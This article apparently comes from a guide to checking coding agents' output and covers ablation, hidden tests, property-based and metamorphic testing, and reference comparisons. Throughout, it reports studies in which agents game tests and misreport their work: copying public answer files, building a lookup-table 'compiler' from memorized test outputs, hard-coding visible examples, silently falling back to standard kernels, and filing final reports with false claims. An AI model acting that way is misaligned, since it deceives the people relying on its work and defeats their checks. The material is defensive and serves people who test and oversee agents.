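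Those final messages are weak evidence either way, because inaccurate reports are common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them.

Other research suggests that agents often bypass existing code. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five related tasks. The share of series in which agents had rewritten existing functions rose from 14 percent after the first task to 51 percent by the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The agents had nearly always read their own earlier functions, so they rarely rewrote them because they had failed to find them.

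Giving one model a short list of the earlier functions raised the share it reused from 30 to 68 percent, but giving it their full source code made no difference. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the gain. Human reviewers may not catch the duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' proposed changes contained more redundant code than people's, but that reviewers reacted less negatively to the agents' changes.

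### Disabling the component

The clinic's fee calculator can show how to run an ablation. The late fee is still 40 dollars or the price of the appointment, whichever is lower, and the agent delivers these two files:

```python
# fees.py, the component the clinic asked for
def late_fee(price):
    return min(price, 40)
```

```python
# website.py, the program the tests operate
def cancel(appointment):
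    fee = min(appointment.price, 40)
    charge(appointment.patient, fee)
```

`min` picks the smaller of two numbers. The test cancels appointments on the website and reads the charges:

```python
def test_late_cancellation():
    assert charge_on_website(price=100) == 40
    assert charge_on_website(price=30) == 30
```

Both assertions pass, although the website never uses `late_fee`. The following procedure exposes this:

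1. Name the component and list the tests that should depend on it. Here these are `late_fee` and `test_late_cancellation`.
2. Run all the tests and confirm that they pass.
3. Make the component return an obviously wrong value:

```python
def late_fee(price):
    return 999
```

4. Restart the website and run the tests again. The listed tests should fail because the patient paid 999 dollars, and unrelated tests should still pass.
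5. Restore the component.

On this website, `test_late_cancellation` still passes at step 4, so the website isn't using the component. If the agent changes the website's calculation to `fee = late_fee(appointment.price)`, the same ablation makes the test fail, as it should.

Returning 999 works better than deleting the function. Without the function, the website might not start, and then every test would fail, even those that don't depend on the fee.

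The tests also have to run the edited file. If they use a packaged copy made earlier, the ablation will have no effect, and a component that the website uses will look unused. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, avoids this by connecting its tests directly to the files the agent edits. A simple check is to call `late_fee(100)` in the test environment and confirm that it returns 999.

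Developers can use the same idea to check a test suite before relying on it. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, requires each suite to reject an empty project and deliberately broken versions of a working one.

### Components that run without doing the work

Developers of GPU kernels have studied this problem closely. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, usually to speed up one calculation in an AI model. An agent asked to write a new kernel can get the right answer by using the standard one instead.

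*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) lists six such shortcuts that appeared during training. The table applies four of them to any requested component and shows whether three simple checks would catch them.

| Shortcut | Search the code for a call | Record whether the component ran | Disable the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing calls the component | Caught | Caught | Caught |
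| The call is in a branch that never runs | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The component runs, but the program ignores its result | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The component only copies a result that other code worked out | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Searching for calls takes little effort, and Tehrani and colleagues do it first, then ask a reviewer model to look for the other shortcuts. But a search can raise false alarms. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) looked for unused code in student projects. In one, the application never used 99.5 percent of the lines. The search also flagged apparently unreachable files in 17 other projects, but a manual check confirmed none of them. The framework starts some of those files by itself.

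*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records which kernels run and rejects any answer where none does. It reports shortcuts in about 10 percent of an earlier model's answers to one set of tasks, even though that model's training had given no reward for code without a kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) uses ablation. It runs the program normally, runs it again with the kernel replaced by one that does nothing, and flags the answer if the output stays the same.

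The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch. Suppose the website calculates the fee and passes it to a component that returns it unchanged. Changing the component to return 999 makes the test fail, so the component seems to calculate the fee.

A component can also do real but trivial work. In a case from *KernelAudit* (2026), the requested kernel ran, but it took only 0.4 percent of the time the chip spent on the task, and standard kernels did the rest. Measuring a component's share of the running time can reveal this when the component is meant to improve speed. That measurement would mean little for a fee calculator, because even a correct one takes almost no time.

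### Using the component from a second program

A more general check is to use the component from a second program, which somebody writes from the component's documentation without copying anything from the first. For the clinic, this could be a small tool for the reception desk:

```python
# reception.py
from fees import late_fee

def test_reception_quote():
    assert late_fee(100) == 40
    assert late_fee(30) == 30
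```

If the component only copies its input, it returns 100 for the first appointment and the test fails. The second program can also reveal that a component works only inside the first one:

```python
def late_fee(price):
    return min(price, website.open_page.fee_limit)
```

This version reads the 40-dollar limit from the page the patient has open. It works on the website, and it passes the ablation check because disabling it changes what patients pay. It crashes at the reception desk, where no page is open.

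The ablation is still needed alongside the second program. In the original example, `late_fee` is correct, so the reception test passes even though the website doesn't use the function. If the clinic later raised the fee to 50 dollars in `fees.py`, reception would quote 50 and the website would still charge 40.

The second program should contain as little logic as possible, because it can easily do some of the component's work by accident. In *Building to the Test*, one of the six pages the researchers wrote included navigation behaviour that the library lacked. They found the mistake by comparing the page with the original table's demonstration pages, and correcting it lowered the library's score from 170 to 148.

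The agent that built the component is a poor choice to write this program, because it may repeat its own assumptions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared an agent's own tests with those of a separate agent that started in a fresh session. The separate agent's tests detected more of the 46 faults planted in three small services, although a few of its expected results were wrong. Using a model from another company did not improve detection further, so a new session without the builder's conversation may be enough, at least for small services. The builder's programs were correct in this study, so the benefit came from detecting planted faults that the builder's tests missed, not from exposing workarounds.

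Existing software can also serve as the second program. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a C compiler that passed all the tests its agents had written but could at first build little beyond a simple program. The researchers used it to build the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) and 17 other software packages, which revealed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

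### Where these checks fail

Ablation needs a component with clear boundaries. The run that produced one file of 1,758 lines had no library function to disable. Some requirements, such as keeping patients' data private, depend on code throughout a program rather than on a single function.

All the tests may still pass after an ablation because none of them checks what the component does. Suppose the website does use `late_fee`, but the only test checks for the message "Appointment cancelled". That test would still pass if `late_fee` returned 999. Before concluding that `late_fee` is unused, somebody should cancel an appointment by hand and look at the charge.

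Backup code can hide a dependency or a failure:

```python
try:
    fee = late_fee(appointment.price)
except Exception:
    fee = min(appointment.price, 40)
```

If `late_fee` stops with an error, the website's backup code calculates the fee instead. An ablation that makes `late_fee` crash would therefore leave every test passing, and the component would look unused even if it normally calculates the fee. Making it return 999 avoids this mistake but can cause the opposite one. If a bug already makes `late_fee` crash every time, replacing its body with `return 999` removes the bug, so the component looks used even though the backup code has been calculating every fee.

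*KernelAudit* includes a real case of such a failure. A requested kernel failed to build, and the program fell back to the standard version without reporting the problem. Three of the six systems used to check the result accepted it. A safer design records each time the fallback code runs and fails the tests if it ran at all.

Finally, the requested component can produce every result the tests check and still be wrong. Suppose `late_fee` returns 40 for every price and the tests only use a 100-dollar appointment. Disabling the function makes the tests fail, as the procedure requires, but a patient with a 30-dollar appointment would still pay 40. Using the component from a second program exposes the error only if that program calls it with other prices.

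## Tests the agent cannot see

An agent can write the expected answers into a program only if it knows which inputs the tests will use. If it sees that a test of the clinic's late fee uses a 30-dollar appointment, it could add a special case for 30 and leave every other low price wrong. **Hidden tests** prevent this because they run only after the agent has finished, and the agent never sees them. **Visible tests** are those the agent can run, or whose results it can see, while it works.

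The software company StrongDM began using hidden tests after it tried to build software without hand-written code. Its agent soon took shortcuts, and the company warns that a function that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test. StrongDM now describes whole tasks from a user's point of view and often stores these descriptions outside the project. The programmer Simon Willison compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is normally expensive.

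### How to build hidden tests

Suppose the clinic's patients can move an appointment as well as cancel it. One visible test moves an appointment and checks the new date. Another cancels an appointment and checks the fee. A hidden test can combine the two:

```python
def test_cancelling_a_moved_appointment():
    visit = book(day=10, price=27)
    move(visit, to_day=15)
    assert fee_if_cancelled(visit, on_day=12) == 0
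    assert fee_if_cancelled(visit, on_day=15) == 27
```

The patient books an appointment for day 10 and, well in advance, moves it to day 15. Cancelling on day 12 should be free because the appointment is three days away. Cancelling on the morning of day 15 should cost 27 dollars, the price of the appointment. (`fee_if_cancelled` tries the cancellation on a copy of the data, so the first attempt doesn't affect the second.) If the program works out the deadline when the patient books and never updates it, both visible tests pass, but a patient who cancels on day 12 has to pay.

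The test uses a new price, 27 dollars, so a stored answer for 30 dollars doesn't help. It also combines moving and cancelling an appointment, which is new too. But it adds no requirement, because the clinic asked for free cancellation until 24 hours before the appointment, and the appointment is now on day 15.

*Relic* (2026) uses file formats to illustrate the difference between a new case and a new requirement. If a program has to read every valid JSON file, a hidden test can use a JSON file that the agent has never seen. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV, a hidden test should not demand a third format. *TestJack* also counts as a requirement anything that follows from the request together with the program's documented behaviour, even if the request doesn't state it.

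Hidden tests often check for things the instructions never asked for. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 141, mainly because the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. When it could not read an application's name, the instructions led agents to report the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent setup had solved the task. After the researchers added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

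The team checked each revised instruction by giving it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the correct solution. The engineer wrote the program from the text alone, and the team kept the revision only if that program passed the hidden tests. The clinic could do something similar by giving its written request to a fresh agent session and running the hidden tests on the result. A person then has to look at each failure, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that the test is unfair. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes 575 specifications that all three of its reviewer models accepted even though no attempt made without the tests had succeeded.

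### How many hidden tests are enough

Suppose a workaround gives the wrong result in a share *p* of real cases, and each hidden test is a real case chosen at random. The workaround passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one test catches it is therefore

```text
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

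If the workaround fails in 2 percent of cases, ten tests catch it 18 percent of the time and 93 tests catch it 85 percent.

| Share of real cases that go wrong | 10 tests | 93 tests | 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 37% | 92% |

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, uses the same formula for faults that appear only in some runs of a program. If a fault appears in 1 percent of runs, a tester needs 458 runs for a 99 percent chance of seeing it. If the tester can raise the rate to 30 percent, 13 runs are enough.

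Choosing cases well can have the same effect on hidden tests. If 2 percent of cancellations involve a moved appointment and the program gets all of these wrong, it will probably take dozens of random tests to find the fault. A test that deliberately cancels a moved appointment will find it immediately.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Ten tests that each move an appointment and then cancel it provide little more evidence than one, because a program that passes the first will probably pass the rest. The formula also assumes that nobody changes the program in response to the results.

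### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. It has 30 tasks, from a reader for JSON files, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which try one feature at a time. An average of 93 hidden tests then check the features in combination, and the specification says that people will use them that way. A reference program passes every test, so a perfect score is possible. The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

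```text
gap = share of visible tests passed - share of hidden tests passed
```

A program that passes all the visible tests and 70 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

The experiment covered around 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models. In each run, a second program, the search loop, repeatedly prompted the agent for a better version and selected which versions to develop further. Every model came close to passing all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely.

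The gap tended to grow with the size of the task, measured by the length of the reference program. At the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But this trend has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

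Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger programs have many more connections between features, and that tests of single features miss these. Some of the growth may also come from having fewer visible tests per line, since the longest tasks had about nine times as many lines as the shortest but almost the same number of visible tests, 54 on average compared with 53. A team that adds visible tests as its program gets longer might therefore see less of this growth.

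Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found that weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden tests. Even the strongest models had a gap between their visible and hidden test scores. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

Giving the agents more time did not reliably narrow the gap. The typical gap never disappeared during the search, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents spent 100 steps trying to speed up 43 GPU kernels. The visible test timed each kernel alone, and the hidden test timed the training of a whole AI model that used the kernel. The share of kernels that improved only on the visible test rose from about 26 percent after ten steps to 58 percent after 100.

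### A lookup table and a disconnected database

One of the largest gaps came from the 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs. The agent had run the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored their expected output. When given a program, the "compiler" looked it up in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

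Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search loop selected the lookup table because it ranked versions by their visible scores. Anyone who asks an agent for several versions and keeps the one with the best visible score can make the same mistake. It is safer to choose with tests the agent has not seen, and then to check the chosen version with a second hidden set, because the first set has influenced the choice.

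The second case is a database that answers questions written in the language SQL. This query lists the departments with more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

`JOIN` matches each employee to a department, `GROUP BY` collects the employees of each department, and `HAVING` keeps the groups with more than five. The agent had written separate code for each instruction. Each piece worked on its own, but the code for `GROUP BY` could not find columns that `JOIN` had brought in from the other table. The database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

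Zhao and colleagues then added combination tests to the visible set. This cut the gap from 35 to 9 points across runs of the SQL task, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The added tests widened the gap by 25 points for the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. The researchers think the extra compiler tests placed conflicting demands on closely connected code.

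The size of the gap doesn't show whether a program got better or worse. A gap can shrink because the program passes fewer visible tests, and on the compiler task some gaps were zero because the compiler did not work at all. Anyone who uses this measure should report both pass rates.

### Cheating or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Their inspection of the programs only partly supports this. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more often features did not work together or the program mishandled unusual cases. They also say that the SQL database was not a deliberate exploit. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap is a difference in test results, not a direct observation of hard-coding or tampering.

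Lack of skill could explain much of the gap. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on the hidden tests. This is consistent with weaker models having larger gaps. But agents closed most of the SQL gap once they could see combination tests, so they could connect the features but had not done so when the requirement appeared only in the specification. The compiler result looks more like a lack of skill.

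Two groups of hidden tests can help separate the causes. The first group repeats the visible tests with new values, so it is no harder for a program written without workarounds. A program that passes the visible tests but fails these was probably fitted to the visible values. The second group combines features. A program that fails only this group has features that don't work together, and someone has to read the code to find out why. Gabor and colleagues found that a reviewer model detected workarounds better than hidden tests did.

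*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used hidden data that was no harder than the visible data. In one task, agents had to predict the results of coin flips from unrelated numbers. A legitimate program can't do better than about 50 percent, so a much higher score means that the program has fitted the visible answers. Accuracy fell on the hidden data by a median of 25 points in the runs that reviewer models judged to be cheating, and by half a point in the other runs. The reviewers could see the hidden scores, so their judgments are not independent evidence. But because a legitimate program should do equally well on both sets, a large gap is much stronger evidence of cheating here than in SpecBench.

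### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents only two visible examples for most tasks, much as a customer might, whereas SpecBench let the agent see dozens of tests. Each of the 25 tasks was to build or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions about a company's data. In ten tasks the coding agent started from scratch, in ten it added features to an existing product, and in five it tried to raise a score on an established benchmark. For the first two kinds, an AI model graded the finished agent from 0 to 100 on six hidden cases, which also tested requirements that were in the written request but not covered by the two examples.

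In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the last visible score was 90 or more. Those 11 had an average hidden score of 9.9, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts, so a very high visible score was no sign of a better agent. Some drop from visible to hidden scores was inevitable among the 11, because attempts chosen for their high visible scores include some that were lucky.

One of the 11 was a 2,073-line script for analysing company data. It looked for phrases from the two visible examples, such as "recognized net sales", and ran queries written for those examples. Its average visible score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and finished at 96. The hidden cases involved other databases. In five of them, the script stopped within a hundredth of a second because it did not recognize the request. In the sixth, it failed because it looked for a table that did not exist.

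Most of the other failures were evidence of poor work, but not of an attempt to deceive. Of 270 hidden cases with a full record, 157 failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time. A customer would notice such a failure at once. Some agents crashed because they tried to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it.

The five benchmark tasks give clearer evidence of fitting to the visible cases. Their visible and hidden cases came from the same collection, so neither set should have been harder. Across 25 attempts, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In 14 attempts, the researchers found code specialized for the visible cases. Luck also contributed to the gap, because each attempt kept the version with the best visible score, and many of these led the next best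 by one case or less.

Some examples should still be visible, because they help an agent understand the request and find crashes. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible examples in a small trial on two tasks, with three attempts under each condition. Showing two examples instead of none raised the average score on the hidden tests by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other. Showing four instead of two made no difference on the first task and lowered the score on the second. The hidden tests then show how well the software handles cases beyond the visible examples.

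### When the answers are within reach

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, observed cheating directly instead of inferring it from a gap. They adapted 34 data-science competitions in which a program must predict values such as house prices. The agent's files included a public test set and its answers. After each round, for up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the score on that set and demanded a better one. The researchers also kept a private test set that the agent never saw.

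A run counted as exploitative if a reviewer model found that the agent had used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round. Usually, the agent copied the answers into its output or trained its prediction program on them. Of 1,326 runs, 403 were exploitative, including at least one on each of the 34 tasks. Only one of the 13 agents had no exploitative runs. The reviewer model's verdicts matched human judgments in 92 percent of the cases checked, and its errors were more often missed exploits than false alarms.

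Here, the stronger agents cheated more. After five rounds, the correlation between the agents' ranking on the private test sets and their ranking by rate of exploitation was 0.77. SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, but the two results are compatible. Stronger models pass more of SpecBench's hidden tests because connecting the parts of a large program takes skill. Copying an answer file mostly requires noticing that the file is useful, which stronger agents probably do sooner.

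The individual runs also show that the gap between public and private scores can miss cheating. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find characters in old Japanese documents. It copied the public answers and scored 100 percent on the public set and zero on the private one. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write out Russian numbers and abbreviations as words. It copied the public answers too, but its program also had ordinary rules that scored 97 percent on the private set, so the gap was only three points.

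Agents exploited the tests sooner when the user put pressure on them. Chen and colleagues ran four agents on three tasks, with one run for each combination. With mild encouragement, the first exploit came after an average of about 20 rounds. With messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", it came after four. When the user was openly abusive, it came after 12, but the private results were the worst of all.

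Instructions also helped, but their effect varied. In this small trial, a direct ban on using the public answers reduced exploitative runs from 12 in 12 to one in 12, while a softer reminder that the answers belonged to a test set left the figure at nine in 12. When Prasad and colleagues warned their agents against shortcuts, the average rate of cheating fell only from 60 to 54 percent. Keeping the answers out of the agent's files is safer than relying on an instruction.

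### Reusing hidden tests

A hidden test gradually becomes visible if the agent learns from its results. Suppose the test of moved appointments fails, and the clinic's manager tells the agent that a patient who moved from day 10 to day 15 was charged for cancelling on day 12. The agent can now add a special case for those dates. The manager can keep the test to check that the fault doesn't return, but needs a new hidden test to find out whether the repair works for other dates.

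Even a bare pass or fail result reveals information when an agent can make many attempts. A workaround that fails in 2 percent of cases has about a 15 percent chance of passing all of 93 hidden tests. If an agent submits five such workarounds that fail in unrelated ways, there is about a 56 percent chance that at least one passes. A manager who keeps sending the work back until the hidden tests pass could easily accept one of them.

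*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) notes that reusing a hidden set during optimization destroys its statistical guarantees, and describes the same problem in searches for better programs. In practice, the damage depends on how much information gets back to the agent. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that repeated testing often does less harm than the theory predicts because little information about the hidden data reaches the people or agents trying to improve the score. It also reports that agents can overfit when given access to the hidden data itself.

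*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an accidental leak. Agents were improving a program that identifies passages in recordings of the Quran, and each failure report included the right answers. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the reports, permanently set aside 107 test items, and scored the final program on those items themselves.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that releases only the overall hidden pass rate after each round, never the details of a failure. This slows leaks but makes the result less useful for repairs. The pass rate gives little information if the hidden set is small, because with four to eight cases, a single case changes it by 12 to 25 percentage points.

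Publishing tests can also leak them to the agent, because developers train new models on text from the internet. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to pass tests whose requirements were not fully stated. The risk is lower for a private project, as long as its hidden tests stay private.

### Tests that share a blind spot

Hidden tests can miss a fault even if they stay completely secret. If the same person writes the visible and hidden tests from the same list of features, anything missing from the list is missing from both. In the clinic, neither set would include the night when the clocks change unless somebody thought of it. Adding more tests from the same source doesn't help, because if none of the cases that the test writer draws from triggers the fault, *p* in the detection formula is zero, however common the fault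 is in real use.

Many published hidden tests come from a single change to a project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write such tests to confirm that change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The tests can therefore be too strict about details and too lenient about the feature itself. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were faulty and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, weak tests were the main fault that human reviewers chose most often. The figure from the AI-assisted review was 4.1 percent.

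Dan and colleagues describe one of these weak tests. The task was to add a cache, a temporary store that saves a program from fetching the same data twice. The hidden tests only checked what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that saved nothing and always reported finding nothing would have passed.

Larger collections also have gaps. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used a comparison similar to PatchDiff's and rejected 26.8 percent of the repairs that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined up to 200 accepted human solutions to each of 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site that hides its official tests from contestants. It found bugs that the official tests had missed in at least 589 of those solutions.

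Other sources of tests can fill some of these gaps. The clinic could ask reception staff which bookings cause trouble, or turn last year's complaints into tests. It could also ask somebody who has not seen the visible tests to write new ones from the request. A fresh AI session is cheaper, but it may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the agent that built the page.

### Keeping tests and results out of the agent's reach

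The hidden tests, their expected answers and the program that records the verdict should all be somewhere the agent can neither read nor change. Moving a test file to another folder doesn't hide it if the agent can open that folder. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) keeps its private tests outside the agent's workspace and reports public and private scores separately. In *AgentSWE*, the agent submits its work, the evaluation system freezes it, and the hidden cases run on the frozen copy in a separate environment.

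A separate environment also exposes work that depends on changes the agent made outside the files it delivered. Dan and colleagues ran each repair in a fresh copy of the project. A few agents that could not download a component had made an imitation of it in their own workspace, so their repairs passed there but failed in the fresh copy. The fresh copy doesn't catch an imitation included in the delivered files, so the team also inspected those files.

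Internet access can undo all of this if the project is public. In an earlier round of the same review, a leading model copied published solutions for 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those results held up after the researchers blocked the site. For a private project like the clinic's, it is usually enough to keep the hidden tests out of any folder, website or account the agent can use.

The person who accepts the work should read the result from the testing system, not from the agent's final message. In *AgentSWE*, agents claimed in 40 final reports that the work was complete, but nine of those reports conflicted with the record. One of the nine described improvements that existed only in a version the evaluation had discarded. The test result should therefore identify the exact version of the program tested, and the clinic should install only that version.

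## Rules that hold for every input, and comparison with another program

Hidden tests work only while they stay hidden, because each one contains an answer that a program could store. A test that contains no answers can instead check a rule that every correct result must obey, compare two runs of the same program, or compare the program with another one. An agent that reads such a test finds no answers to memorize, although it may notice a gap in the rules.

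### Rules for a sorting function

A **property** is a rule that must hold for every valid input, and **property-based testing** checks it on many generated inputs. The usual example is sorting. Suppose the clinic needs a function that puts a list of prices in increasing order. The obvious rule is that the output is in order:

```python
def in_order(result):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
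```

This compares each item with the next one. The cheapest program that satisfies it throws the prices away:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the rule holds. A second rule, that the output is as long as the input, rejects this program but accepts a list of zeros:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    return [0] * len(prices)
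```

The third rule is that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Only a correct sort satisfies all three rules for every input, because a collection of numbers has just one arrangement in increasing order.

The words "each as often as before" are necessary. An example on the front page of Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, compares the *set* of items before and after sorting and then checks the order. A set ignores repeats, so a function that turns 30, 30, 45 into 30, 45 would pass both checks.

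F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 1* works through the same example against an imaginary opponent, the "Enterprise Developer From Hell", who always looks for a wrong program that passes the tests. This developer gets past the length rule by repeating the first item. The tutorial's first check of the third rule was far too slow because it generated every arrangement of the list, and ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements. Checking the rule by counting the items takes almost no time.

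Test writers can play this opponent by writing the simplest program that satisfies all the rules so far. If that program is wrong, they add another rule. For the clinic's late fee (the lower of 40 dollars and the price), a function that always returns 0 satisfies "never more than 40 dollars" and "never more than the price". Once they add "always equal to 40 dollars or to the price", only the correct fee satisfies all three rules at every price, and the test writers don't have to list any expected fees.

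### How a tool finds a failure and simplifies it

In Hypothesis, the finished sorting test looks like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort_prices(prices):
    result = sort_prices(list(prices))
    assert in_order(result)
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(prices)
```

The first line specifies lists of whole numbers, which can include the empty list and lists with repeated or negative numbers. Hypothesis runs the test on 100 of these lists by default. `Counter` counts how often each item occurs. `list(prices)` passes the function a copy of the list. Without the copy, a function could empty the original list and return it, and the test would compare an empty list with itself.

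The first failing input is often long and confusing, so the tool **shrinks** it. It tries simpler versions, for example with one item removed or a number closer to zero, and keeps a version if the test still fails. Suppose a sorting function loses repeated numbers and the test first fails on `[17, -4, 250, 17, 9]`. Shrinking can reduce this to `[0, 0]`, which makes the cause easier to see. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), the failing inputs were small programs. For one bug, they usually had 20 to 40 instructions, and shrinking produced one with four. Hypothesis also saves failing inputs and tries them again in later runs, so a repair has to pass the case that exposed the fault.

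The choice of inputs matters as much as the rules. If a test of the late fee drew 100 prices uniformly at random from 1 to 1,000,000 dollars, it would have about a 0.4 percent chance of including one below 40, so a function that charged everybody 40 dollars would nearly always pass. The test should therefore draw many of its prices from around 40 dollars and below.

### Relations between two runs

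For some programs, nobody can write down the right answer or a complete set of rules for it. When patients search the clinic's site for free appointments, the right list changes with every booking, and working it out takes the same calculation as the search itself. **Metamorphic testing** avoids this by running the program on related inputs and checking how the results relate. For example, narrowing a search must never add results:

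```python
@given(st.integers(1, 365), st.sampled_from(DOCTORS))
def test_narrowing(day, doctor):
    assert set(search(day, doctor)) <= set(search(day))
```

The test picks a day and a doctor, then searches with and without the doctor's name. Between two sets, `<=` means that everything in the first is also in the second. If the agent has stored one list of appointments and returns it whenever a patient chooses a doctor, the test fails on any day whose full list is missing even one of those appointments.

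The same test misses a search that ignores the doctor's name, because the two lists are then identical. A different relation catches that. Each appointment belongs to one doctor, so the doctors' separate lists should add up to the full list:

```python
@given(st.integers(1, 365))
def test_doctors_add_up(day):
    total = sum(len(search(day, doctor)) for doctor in DOCTORS)
    assert total == len(search(day))
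```

If the clinic has three doctors and the search ignores their names, the total is three times too large on any day with free appointments. A search that never finds anything still passes both tests. A third test can catch this by adding a free appointment and checking that a search for that day and doctor finds it.

| Faulty search | Narrowing never adds results | Doctors' lists add up | New appointment appears |
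|---|---|---|---|
| Returns one stored list for every doctor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ignores the doctor's name | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Never finds anything | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Relations for sorting can be weak or strong in the same way. Adding 1 to every number and then sorting should give the same list as sorting first and then adding 1. F# for Fun and Profit shows that a function that returns its input unsorted passes this test. A better relation uses negation, which reverses the order of the numbers. Negating every number and then sorting should give the same list as sorting first, then negating every number and reversing the list. The function that doesn't sort fails this test on `[1, 0]`, but one that always returns an empty list passes both tests.

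A program that does nothing can often satisfy relations that require two results to match, so it helps to include one that requires a difference. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe both kinds for software that runs language models for many users at once. A model's answer to one user should not depend on other users' requests, so one test checks that the answer is the same with and without other traffic. Another checks that when a user asks for a specially trained version of the model, the answers differ from those of the standard version. Software that ignored the user's choice would fail only the second test.

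### Comparison with an older version

A **reference comparison** runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. If an agent rewrites a program, the older version is the natural reference:

```python
@given(st.integers(1, 500))
def test_new_fee_matches_old(price):
    assert new_late_fee(price) == old_late_fee(price)
```

The easiest way for the new function to pass the comparison is to call the old one. The tester can prevent this by recording the old program's answers first and then running the new program on a computer that doesn't have the old one.

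The web browser Ladybird is a good example of a large-scale reference comparison. Its developers wanted to move parts of it from the programming language C++ to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Kling, the project's founder, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the engine that runs JavaScript, the language of scripts on web pages. This part reads a script, builds a syntax tree (a structured version of the script) and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

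Kling decided what to translate and in what order, guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and then had different models look for mistakes. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Kling estimates the translation would have taken several months by hand.

From the start, the Rust version's output had to match the C++ version's byte for byte. Kling compared the syntax trees and bytecode from both versions and found them identical. Both versions also gave the same results on 52,898 tests from test262, a public test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side, and their output matched for every script. Nobody had chosen these scripts as tests, so a translation fitted to the two test suites would probably have failed on them. Ladybird (2026) has since turned the Rust version on by default,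 with a setting that runs both versions together and compares them.

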